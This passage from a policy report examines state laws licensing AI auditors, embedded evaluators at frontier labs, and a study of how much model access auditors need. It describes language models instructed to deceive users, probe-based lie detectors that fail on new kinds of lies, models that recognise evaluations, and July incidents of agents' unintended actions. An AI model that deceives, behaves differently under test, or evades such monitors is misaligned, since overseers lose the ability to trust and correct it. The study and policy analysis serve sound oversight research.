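But the law expressly does not require an IVO's approval, or any audit, to develop or use AI in California. The main practical incentive to hire an IVO is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A developer may therefore hire an IVO partly as legal protection, and it would have little reason to seek a critical report.

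A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier, more ambitious draft that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The enacted law instead requires the agency to consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs must report each year on their methods, funding and any changes in governance, but the law doesn't require them to report their findings.

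AB 1405, by contrast, allows only auditors on a public register to offer or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, starting January 1, 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to publish their procedures, keep their evidence for ten years and have suitable expertise for each audit. They can't audit their own work, and anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months can't take part. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

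Lawmakers dropped a safeguard in earlier versions that barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids this only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could take a job there as soon as that work ends. Registration is not evidence of competence, and the agency must state that it does not endorse the auditors it lists.

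The law does improve audit reports in one way, by requiring auditors to state what they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Without such a statement, a reader of a clean report can't tell whether the auditor looked everywhere and found nothing or never saw the relevant files. If the Illinois law stated the same rule as plainly, companies would find it harder to present a limited audit as a broad endorsement.

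Illinois audits become mandatory on the day California's criteria for approving auditors are due, a year before California has to open its register. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before either state has approved any auditors. Illinois law does not require companies to choose an auditor that California has approved.

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the question and recommend a law. A bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition helped with the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so its optimism about those bills is unsurprising.

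### Whether Washington will override the states

The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that discouraged such laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois lawmakers went ahead anyway, citing the lack of federal action, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the Illinois act stands unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

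Congress has had chances to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The three current proposals for a federal regulator would leave stronger state laws in place, but a later bill could override them. Developers have a reason to want such a bill, because each state law adds its own duties.

Complying with several state laws looks manageable so far. Illinois largely copied California and New York, which use the same computing-power threshold. New York defines a catastrophe as starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while Illinois and New York give them 72 hours. A company can satisfy all three laws by meeting the strictest rule on each point.

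Because there are few frontier developers, a single state also has unusual reach. When Illinois makes a company publish its framework and an audit of it, people in every state can read them, and the audit covers models the company sells everywhere. By contrast, an Illinois insurance examiner usually has to leave an out-of-state insurer's finances to its home state. One determined state could do much of a national AI auditor's work without action by the others, if it had enough skilled staff and access to evidence held elsewhere. Illinois has assigned the task to an emergency management agency and the attorney general's office, but has not yet shown that they have the technical staff.

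Neither governor claims that the states can oversee AI alone. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations", and Pritzker said that states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to.

### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have also begun to let outside assessors work on their premises, though no law requires it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

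In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements are better than the terms of the August inquiry. Someone who already works with a company's systems can look into a problem when it begins, instead of arriving weeks later with six days to investigate seven questions. Embedded staff can also hear from employees about problems that never reach a formal document. Anthropic's right to redact is narrower than OpenAI's was in August, when OpenAI could remove anything that was not public.

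The comparison with bank examiners goes too far, though. A bank can't decline a government examination, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. They can publish what they find but can't order the company to do anything, and no law stops a developer from narrowing the scope or ending the arrangement after an embarrassing report. An assessor who expects to lose access may soften a report even if nobody asks for that.

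OpenAI's right to request delays matters most for problems that other developers share. If an assessor finds a flaw in a common method of confining agents, a short delay gives OpenAI time to repair it, as is standard in computer security, but leaves every other company that uses the method exposed. If assessors had a legal duty to warn a central agency, those companies could get a private warning before publication. Reuters reported in October that the companies' call for independent reviews had led to a fight over what would become public.

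METR now has people inside two of the leading developers. If its agreements let it use what it learns at one company while working at the other, it could notice a problem common to both, which is a kind of pooling. But it would probably miss the same things at both companies. OpenAI has also chosen three other groups with different specialties, which should help with this as long as their agreed scopes overlap enough for more than one group to examine the same questions.

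### How much access an auditor needs

Developers usually resist giving auditors access because it may expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors lose without it, and whether more data or computing power can make up for the loss. They simulated audits in which they could vary all three.

Access meant how far into the model the auditor could see. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the score behind the answer, which shows how confident the model was. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of questions the auditor could ask the model. Computing power meant the size of the auditor's tool, a small neural network (a "probe") trained to carry out the audit. The team trained a probe for each combination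 of access, data and computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

They gave the probes three tasks.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small models with different gaps, and the probe had to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 questions.

Another task was to catch a developer that swaps answers. For example, an auditor might send a lender's model the details of an applicant whom the model would reject. The company could secretly run the model on a similar applicant whom it would accept, and send back that answer. The probe had to distinguish such swaps from honest replies across 1,500 small models.

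In the last task, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. The team used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to judge whether statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive the user.

For fairness, the team measured the estimate's average error. For the other two tasks, it used the same kind of accuracy score that the Michigan team used for the sepsis alert.

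| Audit task | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catching swapped answers | Helped up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helped | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies | Score rose by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rose by at most 0.035 | First hidden layer added 0.13, and each further one 0.01 or less |

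Fairness depends on averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information the auditor needs. The difficulty is getting enough of them. If a model accepts a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and the auditor tests n people from each, the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical distance from the truth) is:

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

Suppose the model accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other. If an audit samples 50 people from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about ten percentage points, as large as the gap. Sampling 5,000 from each reduces it to about one point. New York City's hiring audits have small samples and omit some groups, so they could gain more from additional data than from examining the software's internals.

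Swapped answers are different because "accept" is a plausible reply to almost any application. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance, however many questions it asked and however large its probe was. The layers nearest the input still hold traces of the applicant's details, so a probe with access to them can detect a mismatch with the application the auditor sent. A dishonest company could try to fake the inner layers too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be much harder than changing one answer. Even with full access, an average score of 0.69 is far from reliable, so an auditor would still need other evidence before accusing a company of cheating.

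For detecting lies, the probe gained more from access to one hidden layer than from thirty times as much data. It scored 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. A company could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by showing them only the layer nearest the output. But without any hidden layers, the score ranged from 0.78 on one model to 0.91 on another, so a rule that gives an auditor enough access to one model may give too little access to another.

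The lie detectors also worked much worse on new kinds of lies. A probe with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind it had learned from and 0.67 on average on others, such as false denials of knowledge. On one kind it did no better than chance. More data and more access sometimes made performance on new kinds of lies worse, probably because the probe learned details peculiar to its training examples. An auditor who tests a detector only on lies the auditor has staged could be very confident in it and still miss the lies that matter.

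The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five inputs each, and the language models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers in advance, which real auditors don't, and a better method might do more with the same resources. The exact figures therefore matter less than the contrast between the tasks. A legal right to "access" is too vague if an auditor needs to send many queries for one job and see the model's inner layers for another. A law could instead name the access, data and computing power that each kind of audit requires. Such a rule could prevent mismatches like the one in the August inquiry, which had $400,000 of computing but could not query the main model in the attack.

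### What outsiders can check without legal power

Anyone who can buy an AI product can test its answers without the developer's permission. Researchers, hospitals and state agencies can measure whether a model treats groups differently, submit invented patient cases, compare competing products, and repeat the same questions after an update. These tests require money more than confidential information, and a shared fund could pay for them. Researchers may still face legal threats, as the New York University team did from Facebook.

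Auditors can't be sure that the model they tested is the one everyone else gets. A company that recognizes an auditor's account could give that account a more careful version. Auditors can guard against this by sending some of the same questions through ordinary customers' accounts and comparing the answers, much as the GAO tested ethics boards by posing as a medical company. This doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming more aware of evaluations, so even an honest company may be unable to show an auditor how its model behaves outside tests.

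Testing a company's products doesn't show outsiders how it uses models internally, how well it protects model files, or whether managers followed the company's published framework. Both July incidents occurred outside customer use. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and Anthropic found Claude's unintended actions in its evaluations and internal use. A thorough outside test of the models on sale would probably have missed both.

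Some outsiders see the effects. Hugging Face found the attack on its own servers, and the Philadelphia police received the tip. Illinois will have a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials only have to review developers' reports. The narrow definition of these incidents will exclude most odd visits to websites, and a website's owner usually can't tell which company's model was responsible. To trace a visit, somebody has to ask every developer to search its logs for the time and place it occurred. A private group can ask, but a developer that suspects the visitor was its own model has the most to lose by answering.
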